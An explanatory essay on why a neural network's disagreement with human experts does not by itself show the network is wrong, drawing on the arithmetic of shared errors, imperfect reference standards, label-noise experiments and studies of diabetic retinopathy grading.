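# Why disagreement between a neural network and human experts does not by itself show the network is wrong

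## What a disagreement can and cannot show

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, reports a chest scan as normal. A neural network, a program that learned from scans doctors had already read, marks the same scan as abnormal. The patient either has the disease or does not, so one of the two answers is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Most people would suspect the network, since the radiologist trained for years and the network learned from doctors' readings, and they may well be right. Knowing which one erred requires further evidence, either about this patient or about how often each of them gets such scans wrong.

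### How a network learns and how researchers score it

A neural network learns to read scans from labeled examples, not from rules written by people. Its developers collect a large number of scans and label each one, here as "normal" or "abnormal". The network uses many adjustable parameters to turn an image into a number. A training procedure compares that number with the label, then adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. After many passes through the collection, the outputs mostly match the labels. The procedure adjusts the network to match each label whether or not the label is correct.

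To find out how well the finished network performs, researchers run it on scans that were not used in its training and compare its answers with the right ones, as determined by a method called the reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a person has the condition. It may be a tissue sample, a more elaborate scan, a panel of doctors, or several years of waiting to see who falls ill. The guidance notes that professional opinion and practice determine which method counts as the reference standard, and that some reference standards give the wrong answer for a non-negligible share of people.

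An invented example in the same guidance illustrates the basic measures. Of 220 people, 51 have the disease, so the prevalence, the share of the people examined who have the disease, is 23%. A new test is positive in 44 of the 51, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, is 86%. The other 7 are misses. Of the 169 people without the disease, 168 test negative and one is a false alarm, so the specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative, is 99%.

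A network's raw output is usually a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also causes more false alarms, so a developer can raise sensitivity by accepting lower specificity, without improving the network.

### Counting the disagreements

For a yes-or-no question the arithmetic of disagreement is short. Let *m* be the share of all cases that the network gets wrong, *e* the share that the expert gets wrong, and *b* the share that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the cases in *b* produce no disagreement. They are shared errors. The network is wrong alone in *m* − *b* of cases and the expert is wrong alone in *e* − *b*. Adding these gives the rate of disagreement:

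*d* = *m* + *e* − 2*b*

The network is the wrong party in (*m* − *b*)/*d* of the disagreements. Rearranging the first equation gives *b* = (*m* + *e* − *d*)/2, and putting that in place of *b* yields:

share of disagreements in which the network is wrong = 1/2 + (*m* − *e*)/(2*d*)

The first term is an even split. The second shifts the share from even, in a direction that depends only on whether *m* is larger than *e*. So the network is wrong in most of the disagreements if and only if it errs more often overall. Counting disagreements gives only *d*, which doesn't determine whether *m* or *e* is larger.

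Suppose an expert misreads 10% of 1,000 scans and a network misreads 5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the network is as likely to fail on a scan the expert misread as on any other. The expert then gets 100 scans wrong and the network gets 50 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. Only the expert is wrong on 95 scans and only the network is wrong on 45, so they disagree on 140. An observer who always sided with the expert would be wrong in about two-thirds of those disagreements. The table compares this case with two variations.

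| Expert's errors | Network's errors | Shared errors | Disagreements | Expert wrong | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 50 | 100 | 5 | 140 | 45 | 95 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

In the second row the two error rates are swapped. There are still 140 disagreements, but the side that was wrong more often is now wrong less often, so a hospital that recorded only the disagreements could not tell which situation it was in. The FDA makes the same point about a new test that agrees poorly with an established one. Either the new test is better, or the established test is fairly accurate and the new one is bad, and "there is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation."

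We can check the formula against the FDA's example of 220 invented people, because the guidance also gives their results on an older test and their true conditions. The new test is wrong in 8 people, the older one in 15, and both are wrong in 7, so the tests disagree in 8 + 15 − 14 = 9 people. The new test is wrong in only one of those nine, but anyone who assumed the older test was right would count all nine as errors by the new test.

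Which party errs more can also depend on who the patients are, because an overall error rate mixes misses and false alarms in proportions that prevalence sets. Give the network a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 96%, and the expert 90% for both. Where one person in ten has the disease, 1,000 scans bring 14 misses and 36 false alarms from the network, the 50 errors of the table's first row, against 100 from the expert. In a specialist clinic where seven people in ten have the disease, the network makes 98 + 12 = 110 errors and the expert still makes 100. The network is now the likelier one to be wrong in a dispute, though neither of them reads scans any differently. (For a single alarm, as opposed to all disputes pooled, prevalence shifts the odds again.)

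### Errors that network and expert share

Reviewing only the disagreements misses every error that the network and the expert share. In the third row of the table, both are exactly as accurate as in the first, but they are now both wrong on 40 of the same scans. This halves the number of disagreements, and the network is wrong in one in seven of those that remain, compared with about one in three in the first row. When more errors overlap, there are fewer disagreements, and the less accurate side is wrong in a larger share of them.

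A network and a human expert are most likely to make the same errors when both work from the same incomplete information. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, describe an example from dentistry. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and in a series of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view showed only 27% of the lesions confirmed by examining the tissue. A dentist and a network that both read that X-ray will both miss a lesion it does not show. Hiding the network's output from the dentist does not prevent this, because both still rely on the same image. A network trained on dentists' labels may also have learned to overlook small lesions as they do. Or it may respond to features of the image that dentists do not use and find some of the lesions they miss. Alkhattab and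 Bokhary conclude that a study that takes its correct answers from readings of the same image cannot show which of these has happened.

Studies with an outside check show that how often networks and experts make the same errors varies a good deal. *A Systematic Review*, which covers AI for finding lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer) on chest X-rays, describes one study in which the AI missed 68 nodules that radiologists had found and the radiologists missed 91 that the AI had found. Both missed the nodules in another 89 patients at first, and comparing the two sets of readings would not have revealed them. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, the network and the radiologist gave the same tumour stage in 35 cases, but examination of the tissue confirmed only 33 of them, so both were wrong in the other two.

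In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study of 30 mammograms, the algorithm did poorly on seven cases and the radiologists on six, with one case in common. Independent errors would typically produce an overlap of one or two cases, so the result fits independence, though 30 mammograms are too few to establish it.

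### When the expert's answer is the answer key

Many studies have no tissue sample or record of later illness to check against, so they treat the expert's reading as correct. The network's score is then its rate of agreement with the expert. In the first example, the network is right on 950 of 1,000 scans but scores 86% because it matches the expert on only 860. A perfect network would match the expert only where the expert is right, so it would score 90%, or 1 − *e* for an expert with error rate *e*. A network can score higher than that only by repeating some of the expert's mistakes. The network with 40 shared errors scores 93%, and one that repeats all of the expert's mistakes and makes no others scores 100% while being wrong on a tenth of the scans.

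Medicine has long used the convention behind such scores. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that researchers assume the reference standard is 100% accurate and attribute every disagreement to the test under study. This assumption can bias the results in either direction. Independent errors in the reference standard make a test look worse than it is, but the test can look better than it is if both are wrong about the same patients.

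In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier that was right 80% of the time and compared it with a reference that was right 90% of the time. When their errors were independent, the classifier appeared to be 74% accurate. When every error in the reference was also an error of the classifier, it appeared to be 90% accurate. The formula above gives the same figures. The effect on particular measures can be larger. With shared errors and a prevalence of 10%, 65% of the classifier's positive calls appeared to be correct, when only 31% were. Foody also tested a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss against a reference with 30% shared error. A popular summary score that should have been zero came out as high as 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.

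Even a few errors in the reference classifications can noticeably lower a test's measured accuracy when they are independent of the test's own errors. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated 100 people with a disease and 100 without, then made 5% of the reference classifications wrong at random. The test's apparent sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.9% and its apparent specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%. They also found that if a test had to reach 99% sensitivity or specificity in a trial to be accepted, a perfect test would have more than a 99.999% chance of being rejected with 5% of patients misclassified.

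The same paper examined a real trial of a blood test for sepsis, in which panels of three doctors made the diagnoses used to judge the test. Among the 290 patients on whom all the doctors agreed, the test's area under the curve, a measure of how well it separates the sick from the well, was 0.887. Across all 447 patients, including those whom the panel had to force into one category or the other, it was 0.818. Adding random errors at the rate implied by the doctors' disagreements lowered the 0.887 to 0.815, close to the 0.818 seen in the trial. Sensitivity matched less well, falling from 96.7% to 92.1% in the trial but only to 94.6% in the simulation. Patients on whom doctors disagree are probably harder for the blood test too, in which case some of the decline came from the test's own errors.

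Of the 44 dental studies of AI for apical periodontitis that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, 34 took the correct answers from a reading of the same image the network saw, or left the source of those answers unclear. Two evaluations tested the same family of commercial software. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two readers of the same X-rays, but 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans, which two specialists read without knowing the software's output. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the source of the correct answers cannot explain the whole gap.

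When the comparator is not a reference standard, the FDA asks manufacturers to report positive and negative percent agreement instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity." The calculation is the same, but the new terms do not imply that the results measure correctness. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, applies the same rule to medical AI. Percent agreement has another weakness, because it changes with the prevalence of the condition. In the FDA's hypothetical example, quadrupling the number of healthy people without changing either test lowered positive agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%.

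### Getting from agreement to accuracy

With two readers and no outside check, a researcher observes only *d* and has three unknowns, *m*, *e* and *b*. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same relation in terms of agreement and show that three judges are enough to determine each judge's error rate if their errors are independent and each does better than chance. For any two of them, twice their agreement rate minus one then equals (1 − 2 × the first judge's error rate) × (1 − 2 × the second's). The three pairs give three equations for the three error rates.

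If the first example also includes a second doctor who errs in 20% of cases, the network agrees with the expert on 86% of scans and with the second doctor on 77%, and the two doctors agree on 74%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For the network, the square root of 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 is 0.9, which corresponds to an error rate of 5%. This is the network's true error rate, and the method finds it without using the correct answer for any scan.

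The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, however. Suppose each doctor errs on 10% of scans and, because they trained in the same way, they make the same error on 8%. The network errs on 5%, independently of the doctors. The doctors then agree with each other on 96% of scans and with the network on 86%. From these figures, the calculation wrongly estimates the doctors' error rate at 2% and the network's at 12.5%. When two experts tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement against a network is weaker evidence than it looks.

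The assumption that the judges beat chance also matters, because agreement rates alone cannot distinguish judges who are nearly always right from judges who are nearly always wrong. Platanios, Poon and colleagues point out in a second paper, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), that the observations fit equally well if every true answer is reversed and every error rate is replaced by one minus itself.

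Another option is to measure the expert's accuracy separately. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares formulas that correct a test's sensitivity and specificity when those of the comparator are known from earlier studies. For overall error rates, the equivalent formula is *m* = (*d* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), which recovers the 5% error rate from the 14% disagreement in the first example. These corrections also require the network's errors to be independent of the expert's. If the two share 20 errors per 1,000 cases, disagreement falls to 11% and the formula gives an error rate of 1.25%, a quarter of the true rate, with no sign in the result that it is wrong.

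*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) puts bounds on the accuracy of people and networks instead of measuring it exactly. Two readers who are both right must agree, so frequent disagreement within a group limits how accurate its average member can be. If the members of a large panel match one another in 81% of cases on average, their average accuracy is at most the square root of 0.81, or 90%. The network's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the panel's combined answer, provided that, on cases the panel gets wrong, the network gives the true answer more often than it repeats the panel's mistake. Under that condition, a network that matches the panel on 93% of cases is more accurate than the panel's average member. With this test, Xu and colleagues found several language-processing models that very probably outperform the people who labelled the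 data. A network that copies the people who labelled its training data violates the condition, because it repeats their mistakes, even though it would agree with them very often.

### Where the argument stops

The formula assumes two possible answers. When there are more, both sides can be wrong and still disagree. For example, a radiologist may diagnose pneumonia and a network may label the same case heart failure when the patient has a clot in the lung. If the 5 shared errors in the first example were 5 pairs of different wrong answers, there would be 145 disagreements instead of 140, and in 5 of them neither answer would be correct. The side that errs more often overall is still wrong in more of the disagreements, but showing that one side is wrong no longer shows that the other is right.

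A disagreement does still carry information. In the first example, the network is wrong on 5% of all scans and 32% of disputed ones, while the expert is wrong on 10% of all scans and 68% of disputed ones. A dispute makes an error by either one more likely, which is a good reason to look at the scan again. (Philosophers have argued over how far each party should move towards the other's view.) Once both error rates are known, they limit how often the network can be the one at fault in a dispute, even if we don't know how often the two err on the same scans. With *m* at 5% and *e* at 10%, the network is wrong in at most one third of disputes.

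Sometimes that range is very narrow. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared radiologists with AI services on CT scans of people with suspected bleeding inside the skull. The AI missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 and raised 4. Whether or not the radiologists' 16 errors overlapped with the AI's, the AI must have been wrong in at least 95% of the disagreements. The radiologists could see the AI's output as they worked, so these figures may overstate how well they would have done alone.

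Suspicion of an untested network is reasonable on the same grounds, because bad networks disagree with good experts far more often than good networks do. Suppose an expert has a measured error rate of 2%, and a new network is, as far as anyone knows, equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 20%. At 1%, the network would disagree with the expert on about 30 of 1,000 scans and be wrong in 10 of those disagreements. At 20%, it would disagree on 212 and be wrong in 196. The chance that the network is wrong in any one disagreement is therefore about 85%, even though it has an even chance of being the better reader.

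Testing can confirm such a suspicion. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined X-rays of children with brittle bone disease and found 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. By the study's reference standard, the radiologists were right in 76 of them. The AI was right in 5 of the 30 cases where five radiologists disagreed with it, 5 of the 30 where six did, and none of the 26 where all seven did.

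## Handwritten digits with wrong labels: how a network can outdo its teachers

A neural network can perform better than the labels it was trained on, as an experiment in *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) shows. A network that learned from experts' answers might therefore be right where the experts are wrong. The result contradicts a common intuition, also described in the paper, that the quality of the labels caps the network's performance because the network can at best reproduce them, mistakes included.

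The researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits with known correct labels. They trained a simple network on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose its settings, and tested it on 10,000 more. Before training, they gave each training label a fixed chance of being replaced by one of the other nine digits, picked at random. They did this only once, so a mislabelled image kept the same wrong label throughout training. The test labels stayed correct.

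| Training labels that were wrong | Errors on the test images |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

A teacher who was wrong four times out of five produced a network that was right more than nine times out of ten. (The team chose the settings to suit the 80% case, so the error with correct labels could have been a little lower than 1.01%.)

Suppose the same unreliable teacher had also labelled the 10,000 test images. The teacher and the network would disagree on about 8,090 of them. The network would be right in about 7,340 of those disagreements, the teacher would be right in about 165, and both would be wrong in the rest. A study that used the teacher's labels as its reference standard would score the network at 19%, although its true accuracy is 92%.

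### How the wrong labels cancel out

About 5,000 of the training images show a 3. With 80% of the labels wrong, about 1,000 of these images are still labelled 3. The other 4,000 labels are spread over nine digits, so each wrong digit gets about 444, or 9% of the 5,000. The network's output is a probability for each of the ten digits, and training moves these probabilities towards the labels. Nothing in the images indicates which 3s are labelled 5 and which are labelled 8, so the network fits the labels best by giving images of a 3 a probability of about 20% for 3 and about 9% for each other digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest probability, which is 3.

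This is much like taking a vote among many unreliable witnesses, except that nobody has to tell the network which images belong together. Similar images produce similar outputs because they pass through the same parameters, so the label on one 3 affects the network's output for other 3s.

Learning this way takes a lot of data. Guan and colleagues estimated how much by calculating the mutual information between a label and the true digit, which measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about the digit. A correct label provides 2.3 units, while a label from the set with 80% wrong labels provides 0.044, about a fiftieth as much. So 60,000 of the unreliable labels should be worth 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

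The true digit's lead shrinks as the teacher gets worse. At 85% wrong, it gets 15% of the labels and each wrong digit gets 9.4%. At 90%, every digit gets 10% and the labels carry no information. Guan and colleagues found that test error rose sharply only near this point. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With *K* possible answers and evenly spread errors, certain kinds of network approach the best achievable accuracy as their training data grows, if fewer than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels are wrong. The limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a yes-or-no question, so a network trained on labels such as "disease" and "no disease" can tolerate far fewer errors.

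With limited data, learning can fail well before the theoretical limit. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled digits and added randomly labelled ones. Even with 100 random labels for every correct one, their best network classified 91% of the test digits correctly. But reaching 90% accuracy required 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

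### When the teachers share a mistake

All this assumes that the wrong labels are scattered. Rolnick and colleagues also tried concentrating them on particular wrong digits. The network still learned well as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any other, and failed when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one. The correct label therefore has to be the most common one for each kind of image, which a low overall error rate does not guarantee.

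For example, some people write a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like a 7, though a careful reader can tell the two digits apart. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 training images of 1s are written this way. The teachers label 450 of these 500 as 7s and make no other mistakes. Only 0.9% of the 50,000 labels are wrong, but the network learns that a 1 with a long upstroke is a 7, because 90% of the labels on such images are 7.

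Suppose the network and the teachers label 100 new images of this kind. The network answers 7 every time and the teachers answer 7 about 90 times, so both are wrong on about 90 images. They disagree only on the other ten or so, and the network is wrong on all of those. If the same 450 errors had been spread at random across all 5,000 images of 1s, about 91% of the labels on the long-upstroke ones would have been correct, and the network could have learned to read them.

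Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this distinction with language models. In their main experiments, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieved with correct labels. In a further experiment, they compared two equally accurate sets of labels. The student model became much more accurate than its labels when their errors were random, but barely improved on them when they came from a simpler model that it could imitate exactly.

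They then made imitation as easy as possible by adding the weak model's answer to the text of each question. The student recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

Experts' errors are unlikely to be purely random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which adapts survey research methods to human labelling, traces errors to the item, the labeller and the conditions of the work. An item that misleads one expert may well mislead others.

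### Modelling each doctor separately

The second part of Guan and colleagues' paper is about real doctors grading photographs of the retina, on a five-grade scale, for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who regraded a photograph later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. Developers usually average the grades for each image or take a majority vote, which discards who gave which grade.

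Guan and colleagues kept that information. Their 126,522 training images had been graded by 54 doctors, most of whom graded only a small fraction of the images. They built one network with 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. These 31 "doctor models" shared the layers that process the image. Training on an image adjusted the outputs only for the doctors who had graded it. Given a new image, the network predicted the grade each doctor would give, and the simplest version averaged the 31 predictions equally.

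A second stage of training set each doctor model's weight. If doctors A and B graded an image, the target is the average of their grades. The procedure leaves out the models of A and B, combines the other 29 using the current weights, and adjusts the weights to bring the result closer to the target. So a doctor model gains weight by helping to predict other doctors' grades on images its own doctor didn't grade. If two models are equally accurate, the one whose errors differ more from the other models' errors tends to gain more weight, because it improves the average more.

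The researchers scored the results on 3,547 other images, on which three retina specialists had settled their disagreements by discussion. The last column of the table covers the simpler question of whether the disease is at least moderate.

| Training method | Wrong grade, out of five | Specificity at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the doctors' average grade | 23.83% | 79.60% |
| Model each doctor, weight equally | 21.86% | 81.81% |
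| Model each doctor, learn the weights | 20.58% | 82.69% |

Together, the two steps removed about one in seven grading errors. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further gain. An older method, which estimates each doctor's reliability and corrects the labels before training, lowered the error only to 23.74%. For the simpler question, training the baseline network on all five grades, instead of just "moderate or worse" and "milder", helped much more, raising its specificity from 63.12% to 79.60%.

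These results compare networks only with one another, so they show a better way to use doctors' labels but do not show that the network outdid the doctors. Doctors also receive more weight when they agree with other doctors, so one who avoids a mistake that most of the others make may even receive less.

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method treats each label as a mixture of the model's own answer and a random guess, and learns during training how reliable each labeller is. It works even when every item has only one label, so majority voting is impossible. On three sets of real labels from people of very uneven skill, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. It also helped in simulations where each labeller had their own fixed pattern of errors, although such errors are easier to correct than a pattern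 shared by all labellers.

### Later results on unreliable teachers

The digit experiment was an early demonstration with artificial errors. Much of the recent work concerns language models that learn by reinforcement. The model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the answers that match an answer key more likely. The harm done by a wrong answer in the key depends on whether the model ever produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that if it never does, nothing is reinforced and the problem is wasted. If it sometimes does, training strengthens the mistake.

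Yang and colleagues found that when half of the keys were wrong, the model's most common answers at first improved about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the others, and fell behind only later. Their method corrects keys during this early period. It replaces a problem's key with the model's most common answer when that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent, so the network's answer sometimes overrides the teacher's. In tests where half of the keys were wrong answers that the model was unlikely to produce, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%, about what the model scored without the method when only a tenth of the keys were wrong.

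Other researchers had reported that models learned mathematics nearly as well from answers that were all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answers in one of these datasets and found that at least 16% were correct. The dataset's makers had counted disagreement with the answer key as error, but some problems had several valid answers and the key listed only one, and the checking software sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, a model trained on the remainder was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers had come from the same model before this training, so they were mistakes it could easily repeat.

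Zhu and Kang found similar harm from real human errors. They had to correct 372 of 600 examples of questions translated into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang also tried five training algorithms that might have coped better with wrong answers, but none made up for the loss when half of the mathematics answers were wrong. They did not test the algorithm from Yang and colleagues.

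How far a student surpasses a weak teacher also varies a lot from task to task. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of its AI model Claude searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. Their best method recovered 97% of the performance gap on the chat task used to develop it, compared with 23% for methods that human researchers had tuned. It recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger production model.

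Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, proved that in one mathematical setting a student that imitates a biased teacher cannot get its error below a certain level, however many examples it sees. Their alternative trains the teacher to predict the student's errors on examples with observed outcomes, then uses those predictions to correct the student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, showed that a student may also fail to beat its teacher, even with unlimited labels, if a minority group makes up a different share of the student's training data than of the teacher's. A network could face this problem if its labels came from a teacher trained at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

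*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but a student that learns from one group has an error of 3 and a student that learns from the other has an error of 6. The difference depends on whether the student can reproduce the teachers' largest errors. The paper also proves that comparing the teachers with one another reveals only how their errors differ, not an error they all share. Finding a shared error requires outside information, such as labels known to be correct or, in medicine, patients' own reports of their symptoms.

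## Retinal photographs: single graders, majority votes and agreed verdicts

Unlike handwritten digits, photographs of the retina have no list of correct answers, so researchers have to ask doctors, and doctors disagree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) examined how much it matters how the doctors settle their disagreements.

The disease is again diabetic retinopathy, which damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. The usual international scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The first visible sign is usually a microaneurysm, a tiny red dot where the wall of a capillary bulges. An eye with only microaneurysms is mild. Other signs, such as bleeding inside the retina, make it moderate, and widespread bleeding can make it severe. In the proliferative stage, abnormal new vessels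 grow. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) notes that many screening programmes reduce the scale to a decision on whether to refer the patient. They often draw the line between mild and moderate, so the decision can depend on whether a single red spot is a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage.

### Three specialists, before and after discussion

Krause and colleagues tested their readers on 1,958 photographs from 998 people. Three retina specialists graded every photograph separately, then discussed each one on which they had differed at all until they agreed on a grade. This process is called adjudication, and the agreed grade became the reference standard. A neural network and three ophthalmologists (eye doctors without the specialists' extra training in retinal disease) graded the same photographs. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade fully, 210 showed moderate or worse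 disease by the agreed verdict. The table gives each reader's score for detecting such disease.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, singly | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority vote of the specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, singly | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority vote of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Network | 97.1% | 92.3% |

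The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases, or 11.9%, which emerged only through discussion. In 22 of the 25, the vote had been for no disease at all, so at least two of the three specialists must have graded the eye as healthy and then changed their minds. Overall, discussion changed the majority grade of 113 photographs and raised it in 97 of them. A vote removes scattered errors, as it did with the randomly mislabelled digits, but it doesn't help when most of the voters overlook the same small dot.

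A retina specialist later assigned a likely cause to each of 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority vote and the agreed verdict. The specialist attributed 36% to missed microaneurysms, 20% to artefacts, such as dust or marks on the lens that look like disease, and 16% to confusing microaneurysms with haemorrhages. In 33 of the 39 artefact cases, the majority vote was a higher grade than the agreed verdict.

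Some of the disputes were about definitions. The specialists found the official scale unclear in places, such as on how many haemorrhages in a photograph of the central retina make the disease severe, and they agreed on more precise rules as they went along. All three later said they had graded more precisely than doctors typically do in practice. Some of the differences between a single grader and the agreed verdict may therefore come from the stricter rules rather than from the grader missing signs of disease.

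Graders in routine screening also miss many cases. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared a network with the doctors, nurses and technicians who grade photographs for Thailand's national programme. On 25,326 photographs, the network's sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 97% and the local graders' was 73%. A check on some of the cases where the network and the graders had agreed lowered these estimates to 86% and 61%. Of 398 photographs showing proliferative disease, the local graders would have failed to refer 56 and the network 18.

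### How the answer key changes the network's score

Krause and colleagues also scored versions of their network against two answer keys, the specialists' majority vote and their agreed verdict. The measure was the area under the curve, as in the sepsis trial, and it does not require a cut-off. Take one photograph with the disease and one without, each at random. The area under the curve is the chance that the network gives the diseased one the higher score, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. (The curve itself plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off moves.)

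One experiment raised the resolution of the images given to the network. At 299 by 299 pixels, the size used in earlier work, a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 by 779, it covers about seven. For detecting at least mild disease, the higher resolution brought a gain of only about 1% when measured against the majority vote. Measured against the agreed verdict, the area under the curve rose from 0.952 to 0.984. This means that the
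share of pairs, each with one diseased and one healthy eye, that the network ranked in the wrong order fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. A developer who had only the majority vote would have seen little reason to use the larger images.

This is probably because the majority vote missed many of the faintest cases. Of the 335 eyes with at least mild disease, it graded 80 (24%) as healthy. If a more sensitive network finds the sign of disease in one of those eyes, scoring it against the majority vote counts the correct detection as a false alarm.

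The pattern did not repeat for moderate or worse disease, where the vote missed only 12% of cases. Higher resolution alone raised the network's score from 0.952 to 0.978 against the vote and from 0.942 to 0.960 against the agreed verdict. The gain was larger against the vote, so a weak answer key does not always hide an improvement. After further changes, including more training data and a newer design, the network scored 0.986 against both.

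This did not require agreed verdicts for the training images. The network learned from more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, and a network can tolerate errors in such grades if they are scattered. Krause and colleagues had specialists adjudicate only 3,737 other photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used them to choose between versions of the network. Inaccurate grades do harm at that step because the better version may not get the better score.

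### The network's own errors

On the full five-grade scale, the network disagreed with the agreed verdict on 257 photographs. The grades differed by two or more steps on 56 of them, and in 53 of those the network's grade was too high. It gave a grade of moderate or worse to 48 eyes that the specialists had found healthy. Krause and colleagues attribute the overgrading to their choice of cut-offs, which favoured high sensitivity. That choice is reasonable for screening, where a missed case can lead to loss of sight and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, but the overgrades are still errors.

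In detecting moderate or worse disease, the network missed 6 cases and raised 123 false alarms, while the ophthalmologists' vote missed 34 and raised 31 false alarms. The network therefore made about twice as many errors, and it must have been wrong in at least 66% of its disagreements with the vote, however their errors overlapped. Where the network raised an alarm and the vote did not, the alarm was correct in only 19% to 27% of cases.

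Yet those alarms included at least 28 of the 34 diseased eyes that the ophthalmologists had missed. A clinic that always sided with the ophthalmologists would be right most of the time but would send those patients home. Krause and colleagues suggest that doctors review every photograph the network flags, which would limit needless referrals. This would work only if the reviewers examined the photographs more carefully than the ophthalmologists did the first time.

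### Testing the agreed verdict

All these figures are calculated as if the specialists' verdict were correct. But the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had differed. If all three overlooked the same microaneurysm and the network found it, that would be counted as a false alarm. Some of the network's 123 false alarms may therefore be real disease, but it is impossible to tell from the study how many.

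Discussion also has a weakness, because one person can dominate it. In the 22 moderate cases that at least two specialists had first graded as healthy, the third may have pointed out a lesion that the others could plainly see once they looked, or may simply have been more senior or more stubborn. We can't tell which from the grades alone.

The network took no part in the discussion, so its grades are a partial check on the panel's verdicts. It graded only 6 of the panel's 144 moderate photographs below moderate, so it must have graded at least 16 of those 22 as moderate or worse. It gave such grades to only 3% of the eyes that the specialists agreed were healthy, which suggests that most of the 22 eyes did show some disease. The evidence that the disease was moderate is weaker, because the network also graded 60% of the mild cases as moderate or worse, and its developers had chosen its settings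 to match earlier verdicts reached in the same way.

Some studies are designed so that one person decides the reference answer. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examines 167 datasets used to test AI products that read images of the eye. A single grader supplied the answers for 17% of the datasets, two graders for 26%, and three or more for 25%. For the rest, the developers did not report the number. Some teams settled disputes by discussion or a vote, and others asked a senior clinician to decide. The graders typically saw only the image that the network saw.

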